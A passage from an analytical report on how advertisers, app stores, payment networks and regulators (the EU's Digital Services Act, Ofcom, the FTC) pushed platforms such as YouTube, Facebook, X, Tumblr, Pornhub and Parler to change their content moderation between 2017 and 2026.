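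Griffin worked from policy statements and marketing material and did not check whether platforms classified the same posts in the same way. It is well documented that the standard made rules and tools more alike. It probably also affected decisions about posts, but that effect has not been measured.

### Four episodes compared

| | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, July 2020 | X, from late 2022 | Meta, after January 2025 |
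|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who withdrew | Large brands, including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson | More than 1,000 companies, including Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks | At least 18 GARM members by X's count, then Apple, Disney and IBM in 2023 | No large organised group |
| Revenue at stake | Perhaps 9% of a year's ad revenue | At most about 1% of a year's ad revenue for the planned month | About 17% in the first weeks, about two thirds by 2026 | Little |
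| What the platform changed | Ad checks, tiers and a higher bar for earning money | Some hate speech rules, and shared definitions with advertisers | Advertiser settings, but not its looser approach to users' posts | Nothing in response |
| How long it lasted | Months for most brands, nearly two years for AT&T | One month for most | Still continuing in part in 2026 | Not applicable |

The YouTube boycott began after The Times of London reported in early 2017 that ads for well-known brands were appearing beside extremist videos. Analysts at Nomura Instinet estimated that it could cost Google $750 million, about 9 percent of the $8.2 billion YouTube earned from advertising that year. YouTube responded with measures that outlasted the boycott. It began automatically checking whether each video eligible for ads was safe for brands, introduced its three tiers, and raised the audience a channel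 needed to earn anything. Thousands of small video makers lost their income as a result.

In the Facebook boycott, civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on the site for July 2020 to press it to do more about hate speech. Facebook told investors that summer that its 100 largest advertisers brought in 16 percent of its revenue. A rough upper estimate of the loss is therefore $1.1 billion, or about 1.3 percent of a year's ad revenue, assuming all 100 left for the whole month and nobody else did. Many of the 100 stayed. Griffin judges that the boycott hurt Facebook more through bad publicity than through lost money. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and most were.

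Facebook changed some rules that summer and autumn, including the one on Holocaust denial, but the boycott was only one of several pressures on it.

Advertisers began leaving Twitter within weeks of Musk's purchase. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, labelled the site "high risk", and brands including Balenciaga paused or stopped their ads, according to the University of Padova's summary of Madio and Quinn's work. Media Matters estimated in November 2022 that half of Twitter's 100 largest advertisers had stopped advertising there or appeared to have stopped. Those 50 companies had spent about $750 million on the site that year, equal to 17 percent of Twitter's 2021 ad revenue. A second group, including Apple, Disney and IBM, left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and Media Matters reported that ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi ones. Days later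 Musk directed an obscenity at the departing advertisers.

X made one concession to advertisers, offering them three levels of sensitivity by August 2023, much like YouTube's tiers. It tried to win them back with these settings while keeping its looser approach to users' posts.

After Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, no comparable campaign formed. EMARKETER's *Brand Safety on Social Media in 2025* describes a "new normal" in which several large platforms, including Meta, X, YouTube and TikTok, leave more of the work of flagging posts to users. Advertisers who objected would have had few large platforms left to move to. This suggests one way a policy cascade could sustain itself, with each platform that loosens its rules making it harder for advertisers to punish the next. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happened.

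### Advertising revenue by year

The table gives advertising revenue in billions of dollars. The figures come from company accounts, except those for X in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The 2023 figure is an estimate reported by Bloomberg. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) takes the 2025 and 2026 figures from the accounts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk took Twitter private in 2022, and SpaceX acquired X indirectly when it bought xAI, his AI company.

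| Year | YouTube | Facebook (Meta) | Twitter (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.2 | 39.9 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 11.2 | 55.0 | 2.6 |
| 2019 | 15.1 | 69.7 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 19.8 | 84.2 | 3.2 |
| 2021 | 28.8 | 114.9 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 29.2 | 113.6 | 2.2 (first half) |
| 2023 | 31.5 | 131.9 | about 2.5 |
| 2024 | 36.1 | 160.6 | – |
| 2025 | 40.4 | 196.2 | 0.87 (first half) |
| 2026 | – | – | 0.71 (first half) |

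Neither the 2017 nor the 2020 boycott is visible in yearly ad revenue. YouTube's grew by 37 percent in the year after its boycott, and Facebook's grew by 21 percent in 2020, though both might have grown faster without the boycotts. Meta's ad revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025, the first year of its looser rules. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta's ad revenue, ad prices and number of ads shown were all still rising in the third quarter of 2026.

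X earned $367 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $1.08 billion in the same quarter of 2022, the last that Twitter reported as a public company. There had been signs of a recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that X told investors its ad revenue in February 2025 was 4 percent higher than a year earlier, while income from subscriptions and data licensing rose by 30 percent. But ad revenue in the first half of 2026 was 18 percent lower than a year earlier.

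The company blamed a short disruption during its move to a new advertising system. Techdirt points out that the company's finance chief credited the same system with the small rise between the first and second quarters. Techdirt's figures imply a second-quarter fall of $59 million from a year earlier, while MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) puts it at $83 million.

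Advertisers left X partly for reasons other than its content rules. Musk's posts put some off, and he had dismissed many of the people who sold ads. A weak ad market explains little of their departure, since Meta's ad revenue fell by only 1 percent in 2022 and then recovered.

### Why the pressure worked on some companies

Twitter depended on large brands far more than Facebook did. It told investors in 2021 that about 85 percent of its ad revenue came from brand advertising, which aims to make people think well of a company and seldom leads to an immediate sale. A car maker that stopped buying such ads on Twitter could spend the money on television ads instead and notice little difference.

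Facebook had more than nine million advertisers in 2020, and many were small firms that used it to find customers and could count the resulting sales. An online shop that joined the boycott would have lost orders that week. Small firms are also hard to organise, and campaigners have less to threaten them with because journalists rarely write about them.

The owner's attitude matters too, but mainly in combination with the size of the loss. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, much as Musk controls X, and could also have ignored advertisers in 2020, at a loss of perhaps 1 percent of a year's revenue. Musk was willing to lose more than half. He had told investors that ad revenue would reach $12 billion, so he had not planned on these losses, but he did not change course to avoid them. He has even less reason to now, because SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was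 $7.8 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion*), and X's ads brought in less than 5 percent of it.

In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform whose advertisers will pay little has less revenue to protect by moderating. This may describe X after 2022. Once its most cautious advertisers had left, stricter rules would have been profitable only if they brought those advertisers back, but some had left because of Musk himself.

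What advertisers asked for may predict how much a platform changed better than the size of its loss does. YouTube faced a moderate loss and changed a good deal, while X lost most of its ad revenue and changed little. In 2017 advertisers wanted control over where their ads ran, which YouTube could provide at the expense of its video makers without banning much. In 2020 campaigners wanted Facebook to change what its users could post. Satisfying the companies that left X would have meant reversing the policy that Musk had bought the site to introduce.

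### GARM's closure and X's lawsuit

In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising companies to cut off income to platforms, podcasts and news outlets it disliked. X sued the WFA and several of its members in August, a month after announcing that it was rejoining GARM. X said that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, that dozens more had cut back sharply, and that the boycott had cost it billions of dollars. The defendants eventually included Mars, Nestlé, Shell, CVS, Colgate-Palmolive, Lego and Pinterest, which competes with X for ads.

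Two days after X sued, GARM said it was shutting down because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

In March 2026 Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed X's suit. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that she held X had described no injury to competition, which antitrust law protects, even if the companies had staged a group boycott. X had not alleged that they meant to help a rival platform corner the market, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. They had "merely decided that they would not buy from X". X cannot bring most of the claims again. Another federal court in the same district dismissed a similar suit by Rumble, a video company with ties to Donald Trump, though JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*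 notes that Rumble remained free to refile.

X appealed, then dropped its claims under a settlement that the two sides announced on 29 July 2026. The WFA said it would not revive GARM or create anything similar (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). X therefore got much of what it wanted even though it had lost the case. Other trade bodies have presumably noticed that the cost of defending a lawsuit closed GARM long before a judge considered whether the claims had merit.

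### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Six companies dominate the advertising agency business, buying space on behalf of brands. When one of them, Omnicom, bought another, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, approved the deal with conditions. The final order of September 2025 bars Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political views unless an individual client tells it to (FTC, 2025).

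In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018. The FTC alleged that the agencies worked through GARM and an American trade association to set a common floor that cut off sites labelled as "misinformation". All three settled at once. Havas, the last of the group, later agreed to a similar order, and the court approved all four orders.

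The terms for WPP's American media business appear in the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026). For ten years, WPP may not:

- agree with other agencies to restrict business with any publisher over its news or political commentary;
- agree with outside bodies to direct clients' spending according to political viewpoint, journalistic standards set by others, or commitment to diversity;
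- rely on lists that rank or exclude publishers on those grounds.

The order treats a judgment that something is misinformation as a judgment about viewpoint. It exempts lists that a client expressly requests, but WPP may not offer one client's list to another. A monitor paid by WPP will oversee compliance for up to five years. WPP admitted no wrongdoing.

A brand can still refuse to advertise on any site, but it now has to decide for itself which sites to avoid. For example, a restaurant chain with two marketing staff might have relied on its agency to keep its ads off conspiracy sites. The agency can no longer do so by default or give the chain the list it made for a larger client. The chain must work out what it objects to and instruct the agency accordingly. Many companies of that size will probably not bother.

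The orders exclude fraud from the protected grounds and do not mention pornography or graphic violence. They weaken advertisers' influence mostly over false claims and political speech, where platforms had already loosened their rules. The orders also came too late to explain those changes, since Meta announced its own in January 2025. GARM had closed five months earlier, which may have made Meta less worried about an organised response from advertisers. But Facebook had learned in 2020 that it could withstand a boycott, so GARM's closure probably made only a small difference.

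### Unlawful collusion or protected choice

The FTC's case concerns competition between agencies. An agency can win clients by offering better or cheaper protection for their brands, and one client may want much stricter protection than another. If the agencies agree on a single floor, they no longer have to compete on protection, and clients lose the choice. On this view, it doesn't matter that the agreement was about misinformation rather than price. The FTC adds that the agreement "distorted the marketplace of ideas" by cutting off disfavoured views.

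The advertisers argued that GARM's standards were voluntary and that each company had decided for itself. They told Boyle that X could not name who had agreed to leave, or when or where they had done so. It is similarly hard to tell whether platforms that change their rules within days of one another have coordinated. The eighteen companies that left Twitter in two months may have planned it together, or each may have read the same news about slurs and layoffs and not wanted its ads there. GARM published its standards, so there is no dispute that they existed, but the evidence that companies agreed to leave together is much weaker.

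Boyle did not have to settle that question, since she found that the claim would fail even if they had. Her ruling does not directly contradict the FTC's theory, which is about harm to the agencies' clients, not to X. No court has tested that theory at trial, because the agencies settled.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group in Washington, objects that the FTC has used competition law against lawful speech. The group argues in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the agency focused on an unlikely boycott of political publishers and neglected more ordinary harms from combining two giant firms. According to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025), Elise Phillips, the group's policy counsel, said the order involves the government in choosing which outlets get advertising money.

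People other than conservatives also worry about a common standard. Griffin worries that commercial preferences push out political content and minority voices, and also thinks advertisers' standards have made platforms too uniform. Griffin doubts that large advertisers' interests will generally match those of the racial justice groups that encouraged the 2020 boycott.

Two Supreme Court decisions are relevant to advertiser boycotts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the court held that the First Amendment protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it denied that protection to lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the government raised their fees. The companies that left X look more like the lawyers because they were businesses protecting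 their brands. But they were not seeking a better price from X, and many said they objected to what it published, which is closer to the Mississippi boycott.

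## App stores and payment companies

A platform that loses an advertiser can look for another, but it has few substitutes for the app stores it needs to reach users or the card networks it needs to collect money. Apple and Google run the stores from which nearly all American phone users get their apps, and Visa and Mastercard set the rules for most card payments. When one of these companies imposes the same rule on several competing platforms, the resulting policy changes have a shared cause.

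These disputes usually start when a journalist, a campaign group or an app reviewer finds something illegal or embarrassing on a platform. The app store or payment company then cuts off the platform or threatens to, and the platform bans whatever it thinks caused the trouble.

Content demands from the payment industry pass through several companies. The card networks write the rules, banks called acquirers hold merchants' accounts and answer to the networks for what merchants sell, and processors such as Stripe deal with individual sites. A site often hears only from its processor, which may not know exactly what the network objects to.

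### Tumblr, 2018 to 2022

Tumblr, a blogging site that opened in 2007, allowed pornography for more than a decade. In mid-November 2018 its app disappeared from Apple's store. Meyer (2018, *Apple Pulled the Tumblr App Without Explanation*) reported that users had been able to upload photographs of child sexual abuse. Tumblr said it checked every image against an industry database of known abuse material, but an audit had found images that the database did not yet include. Tumblr deleted them, and The Next Web (2018) noted that this seemed to end the matter.

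The app stayed out of the store, however. On 3 December, Tumblr announced that it would ban "adult content" from 17 December (Stampler, 2018, *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy*). The ban covered images of sex acts and most photographs of nudity, but allowed written erotica and nude art. Apple had restored the app by 13 December.

Apple complained about child abuse images, which were illegal and which Tumblr had already deleted, but Tumblr's ban removed lawful material. A former Tumblr engineer quoted in the blog post *Tumblr vs. the App Store* describes how the complaint led to the ban. Staff asked Apple what it would accept and got vague answers, so they kept resubmitting the app with an unfinished pornography filter until the app looked clean enough. Even in normal times, a reviewer found pornography in about one in five updates and rejected them.

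Apple was probably not the only cause. 9to5Mac's *Tumblr set to remove all adult content from platform* reports that Tumblr's chief executive said the ban followed months of thought. EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* adds that Indonesia had blocked the site over pornography and that FOSTA, a 2018 American law, had made platforms liable for some posts tied to prostitution. Verizon, the phone company that then owned Tumblr, therefore had its own reasons to want the material gone. Tumblr's removal from Apple's App Store more clearly explains why the ban came that month and covered so much.

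Visits to Tumblr fell from about 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019. This drop is a better measure of the ban's effect than the site's sale price, which other factors also lowered. In August 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr to Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, for about $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013, but had written off nearly half of that within three years, well before the ban (Axios, *A look at Tumblr's fall as it changes hands once again*, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that young users had been leaving for years. Automattic also took on Tumblr's staff and losses, which reduced the price it would pay.

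Apple's demands continued after the ban. In December 2021, Tumblr restricted searches in its iPhone app to stay in the App Store, and the blocked tags included "girl" and "sad". It later added a setting that let users see the hidden results.

Many users wanted Tumblr's old rules back. In September 2022 Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, explained in a post why he could not restore them. The Independent's *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography* reports that he agreed in principle with the former policy of "go nuts, show nuts", but said that a service in 2022 could no longer run on the rules Tumblr had in its first year. He gave four main reasons: card companies' hostility to pornography, app stores' rules, new requirements to verify age and consent, and the growth of images shared without consent. About 85 percent of Tumblr's page views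 came through its mobile apps, and he thought a permanent ban by Apple would probably force the site to close.

*Censorship and the porn tech stack* also reproduces Mullenweg's description of what a new adult social network would need. It would have to reach iPhone users only through the web, have Android users install its app from outside Google's store, take payment in cryptocurrency, and verify users' ages and identities. He put the cost at $7 million or more a year for every million daily users. He had an interest in blaming Apple, since his users were angry with him, but Tumblr's record supports much of what he said.

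In November 2022 Tumblr partly reversed the ban. The Independent's *Tumblr allows nudity back on its platform* reports that users could again post nudity if they labelled it, but not images of explicit sex acts.

### Why Twitter and Reddit kept what Tumblr banned

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube already banned pornography when Tumblr did, so they had no need to copy its ban. Twitter and Reddit allowed pornography and continued to do so. Because Apple is not known to have removed either of their apps over pornography, they offer a rough test of whether platforms copy a rival's ban or respond to the same outside pressure. Tumblr's ban alone was not enough to make them change their policies. The test is weak, though, because neither had much to gain from copying Tumblr while its users were looking for somewhere else to go.

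Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and services that people use mainly for it. But an app that shows posts from a web-based service may include "incidental" adult content if the app hides it by default and users turn it on through the website. Google's store has a similar rule, which requires a filter that takes at least two actions to switch off.

Pornography was a minority of Twitter's use, so Twitter could argue that it was incidental, but Tumblr could have argued much the same. While Tumblr was preparing its ban, the engineer and his colleagues searched Twitter and Instagram for the terms that had led Apple to reject their app, and found plenty of pornography. Mullenweg guessed that Twitter and Reddit were too big for Apple to block and that Apple had made an example of Tumblr. Nobody outside Apple can confirm this, but it explains what happened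 better than the written rules do.

The threat of removal still limited what Twitter did. In 2022 it was planning to compete with OnlyFans by letting people sell subscriptions to adult material. Platformer's *Twitter's other porn problem* reports that the company paused the project after an internal team found that it could not reliably detect child abuse or non-consensual nudity. A former employee said that managers had also been warned that the plan could lead Apple to restrict or remove the app. A comparison of written policies would not show this effect of Apple's rule. X stayed in the store when it formally allowed adult content in 2024, and also during the scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok.

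### Pornhub and the card networks

Pornhub let anyone upload a video. PayPal stopped serving its parent company, MindGeek (now Aylo), in 2019. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, met Visa and Mastercard in 2020 and asked them to do the same, according to Fortune (2020). Both card companies kept processing payments until that December, when a New York Times column described videos on the site showing the abuse of children.

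Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading on 8 December 2020. Two days later, Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site, and Visa suspended them pending an investigation (Gizmodo, 2020). On 14 December, Pornhub took down roughly 10 million videos from unverified users, most of its library. The card networks did not resume payments, even though Pornhub's checks later went beyond what the networks require of adult sites.

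Pornhub could still earn money from advertising. In July 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit by Serena Fleites, whose abuse as a young teenager appeared in videos on the site. Within days Visa and Mastercard also stopped payments to the advertising business of MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, Finextra reports. Mastercard said the ruling had made it aware of advertising revenue "outside of our view".

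By then Mastercard had turned its response to one site into rules for all adult sites that take its cards. Since October 2021, these sites have had to verify the age and consent of everyone who appears in a video, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints promptly. Techdirt's *Prudish Mastercard About To Make Life Difficult For Tons Of Websites* (2021) argued that Mastercard had designed some of the rules to appease the campaigners. Whatever the motive, competing adult sites adopted the same checks at about the same time without following one another.

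### Four later disputes over payments

| Platform | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OnlyFans, August 2021 | Banks rejected transfers connected with the site, according to its chief executive | Announced a ban on sexually explicit material on 19 August, to start on 1 October, and dropped it on 25 August |
| Steam, July 2025 | Processors said that certain adult games could break the card networks' rules | Withdrew hundreds of games and banned material that breaks payment companies' standards |
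| Itch.io, July 2025 | Processors began reviewing the site after a campaign about the same kind of game | Hid all its adult works from search on about 23 July, then restored the free ones from 31 July |
| Civitai, April and May 2025 | Its card processor objected to sexual material | Banned several kinds of extreme content in April, lost card payments in May anyway, and then banned models that imitate real people |

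OnlyFans earned most of its money from the material it proposed to ban, so the ban would have hurt it almost as much as losing its banks. This gave it a strong reason to make the dispute public. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, named BNY Mellon and JPMorgan Chase in the Financial Times. The next day OnlyFans said it had obtained the assurances it needed. It never published them, so it is unclear whether the banks changed their position or had asked for less than a ban from the start.

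The dispute over games began with Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls. In July 2025 it published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, the largest store for computer games, explained that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying its other games too. Itch.io, a much smaller store for independent developers, said it had acted too quickly to give developers notice.

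On 1 August Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors, which had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because a network can write a vague rule, a processor can read it cautiously, and a store can then remove a game that nobody at the network has reviewed.

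Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. In April 2025 it met some of its payment processor's objections, but the processor still left a month later. Civitai also cited new laws when it banned models of real people, so the payment dispute may not have been the main reason for that ban. This is the only case here in which the product was AI, and the processor treated it much as other gatekeepers had treated adult websites.

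### Parler, January 2021

Parler, a social network that opened in 2018, advertised itself as a home for free speech. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) describes a dataset of 183 million posts by 4 million users, along with profile data for more than 13 million accounts. After the attack on the US Capitol, Trump lost his accounts on other platforms, and critics accused Parler of leaving threats of violence online.

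Google removed Parler from its store on 8 January 2021. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a moderation plan and removed the app the next day. Amazon then ended its hosting contract, and Parler went offline on 10 January. Tumblr still had its website when it lost an app store, but losing hosting took Parler's website down too. The three companies acted within about two days. They were responding to the same events, but copying probably played a part as well, because Dorsey's remark that companies felt emboldened by one another was about these decisions.

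*Comparing the Language of QAnon-related content on Parler, Gab, and Twitter* (2021) notes that Parler came back online in 2021 with different providers and without its old posts. Apple readmitted it that May, after Parler agreed to hide hateful posts from iPhone users. Some of those posts remained visible on Parler's website, which Apple did not control.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examines where Parler users went while the site was down. It uses two panels that recorded Americans' activity on computers and phones to compare active Parler users with similar people. The chance that a Parler user visited another fringe network, such as Gab or Rumble, on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did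 not fall. The study covers about six weeks and measures visits, not what people read or wrote. Similar sites stayed open when Parler was removed, as usually happens.

*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxic language among existing users who came back fell after Parler adopted stricter guidelines, while links to questionable sources rose. The most hostile users may simply have left, and the study could not track what departed users wrote elsewhere. Parler's gatekeepers changed what appeared on Parler, but the evidence that they reduced extremism in general is poor.

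### Why small sites give way faster

A small site often depends on one processor's standard terms. Suppose it sells $10 million of games a year by card, of which $1 million are adult games. If it keeps the adult games, it risks losing all its card sales for a year. Dropping them costs $1 million, so it should drop them if it thinks the risk is above one in ten. A large store with contacts at the processor might learn that the risk is one in fifty and keep the games. A small store that cannot get a clear answer may guess one in five and ban them under the same rule.

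One processor serves thousands of small sites, so a single decision can reach all of them in days. Small sites also have few staff to review material, so removing a whole category is quicker. Steam withdrew selected games, while the smaller Itch.io hid all adult content. Size protects a platform less when it is known for the disputed material. Pornhub was one of the most visited sites in the world and still lost its card payments, because the card networks could drop it with little public complaint.

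### Private censorship and legal risk

EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that gatekeepers such as Apple have an outsized influence on speech, and that marginalized people lose places where they had built communities. Neither Apple nor the card networks answer to the users affected. Apple warns developers in its guidelines that it will reject anything "over the line", and explains where the line is only with a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". John Gruber, who writes about Apple, compares its stance to Disney's wish to keep its brand away from gambling, and points out that iPhone owners can find pornography on the web. *Tumblr vs. the App Store* accepts that Apple may have rules but calls it indefensible that Apple can't tell developers what they are. Gruber's defence is harder to apply to card networks, because a shop that loses them has no equivalent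 of the open web.

The card networks can reply that they face legal risk themselves, since Section 230 does not bar some sex trafficking claims. In Fleites's case, the judge wrote in 2022 that harm to victims was "entirely foreseeable" if Visa knowingly let its network serve MindGeek's sale of child abuse videos, although he found no basis for saying that Visa took part directly, Vice reports. A second judge dismissed all the claims against Visa in September 2025. He held that continuing a business relationship after warnings is not enough to show a conspiracy, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). In July 2026 he let the federal conspiracy claim proceed because new allegations that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment went beyond routine business, according to Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026).

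This is a good defence of the decisions on Pornhub, whose advertising business was cut off within a week of a ruling against Visa. It works poorly for Steam and Itch.io, because many of the games were lawful fiction and the rule the processors cited was about Mastercard's reputation. The critics have the stronger case wherever a complaint about illegal material leads to a ban on legal material, as it did at Tumblr.

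Competition between gatekeepers would weaken this power. Apple must now let iPhone users in the European Union and Japan install apps from other stores. It still reviews those apps, but only against some of its guidelines, which don't include the ban on pornography. In February 2025 a pornography app became available on iPhones in the European Union through one of these stores, over Apple's objections.

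## Governments and the question of a shared cause

Governments, like card networks and app stores, can put pressure on several rival platforms at once, so they could be a shared cause when those platforms make similar changes. In Europe this pressure has come mainly through laws that require platforms to manage certain risks. In the United States the First Amendment rules out most such laws, so politicians have relied on hearings, lawsuits and threats.

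### Law as a floor

A legal duty sets a minimum for how strictly platforms moderate, so a company can't attract users by moderating less than the law requires of its rivals. It has no effect on rules that are much stricter than that minimum. Most of the rules that platforms loosened after 2022, such as those on misgendering and on claims about past elections, covered speech that is legal in much of Europe too.

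The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties, including a yearly risk assessment, on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *The Commission takes the lead*, a review of enforcement by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, each company must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take adequate measures against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

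Temu, an online marketplace, received the largest DSA fine by mid-2026, €200 million. It based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and many of the chargers that investigators bought there failed basic safety tests. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of such ads with billions of views in the EU, and a risk that stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments.

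In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), almost two years after opening its case (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The grounds were misleading blue checkmarks, a poor database of advertisements and too little data for researchers. None concerned what X lets people post. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the last two problems, although a board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). The US government has joined Musk's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

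A separate EU case deals with sexualised images that X's chatbot Grok made of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as low risk. The case was still open in December 2026. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can do about more contested material if it cannot act where the content is plainly illegal.

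Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has required services that allow pornography to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Reddit, Bluesky and X all introduced checks for British users that month, and the law is a clear shared cause. Ofcom, the regulator, enforces the duty. In September 2026 it fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026).

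Ofcom has also pressed X on illegal hate and terrorist content. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on what happens to posts that users flag. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed faster reviews but left Ofcom worried about how well X removes illegal posts. Ofcom opened its own Grok investigation in January 2026, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, as Digital Policy Alert notes.

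The main dispute of 2026 began in February, when Ofcom told Meta, TikTok and X to supply detailed figures on how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies called this disproportionate, and X described it as the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. On 30 October the High Court rejected their challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Outsiders judging whether a platform has loosened its moderation have most lacked figures on what users saw, and these would cover three rivals at once.

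Meta has a second case pending, over how fines under the act are calculated. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, and Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2026) explains that Meta wants Ofcom to count only British revenue. If Meta wins, breaking the act's minimum standards will be much cheaper.

### The EU's disinformation code

Platforms also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Signatories chose from about 130 measures, such as working with fact-checkers or labelling political ads. Twitter left in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, replied that the company could not escape regulation, because the DSA would bind it from August.

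No other large platform left with it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok did not narrow their promises until January 2025, twenty months later. The table uses counts from *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that had signed the code itself.

| Service | All promises, 2022 | All promises, 2025 | Fact-checking, 2022 | Fact-checking, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
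| LinkedIn | 99 | about 50 | 11 | 0 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | 11 | 0 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | 9 | 0 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 11 | 8 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | 11 | 9 |
| All 11 services | 855 | 586 | 73 | 26 |

The number of promises fell by 31 percent, which slightly overstates the retreat. Google's advertising arm and TikTok dropped 48 promises on political ads, more than a sixth of the total cut, saying they don't accept such ads.

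The Commission was about to turn the code into a formal code of conduct under the DSA. This is an obvious explanation for the timing, and it involves neither Twitter nor Washington. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that independent auditors would then check each promise every year. The prospect of enforcement thus weakened the written promises, at least at first, because a company that had signed up to many of them in 2022 had a strong reason to withdraw from any that an auditor might find it had not kept. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a European network of fact-checkers, argues that some platforms had ignored these promises for years before abandoning them.

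Microsoft made the deepest cuts, dropping about half its promises on each of its three services, although it was not the main target of American complaints about censorship. That supports the audit explanation. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all filed their new lists around the time Donald Trump returned to office, so politics may also have made the cuts easier.

TikTok kept some fact-checking promises on the condition that other signatories with similar services did the same. Few public documents tie a platform's conduct to its rivals' so openly. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to withdraw if Meta did. Neither had withdrawn by March 2026, according to EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026), though YouTube had already dropped every fact-checking promise. Either TikTok does not count YouTube as similar or it does not apply the condition strictly.

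Written promises may have meant little in any case. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they remained peripheral and knew little about how platforms used their work.

### The complaint against the Biden administration

American politicians have pressed platforms both to remove more content and to remove less. In 2021 officials in Joe Biden's administration urged companies to remove false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, and that July Biden said the platforms were "killing people". In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several people whose posts had been restricted sued the administration, arguing that it had used private companies to censor speech that the First Amendment barred it from censoring directly.

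A federal judge in Louisiana agreed in July 2023 and barred many officials from contacting platforms about lawful posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but found that the White House, the FBI and others had probably gone too far. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the order, six to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the people suing had not shown that any official's pressure caused a platform to restrict them. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and some had tightened their Covid-19 rules before the officials contacted them.

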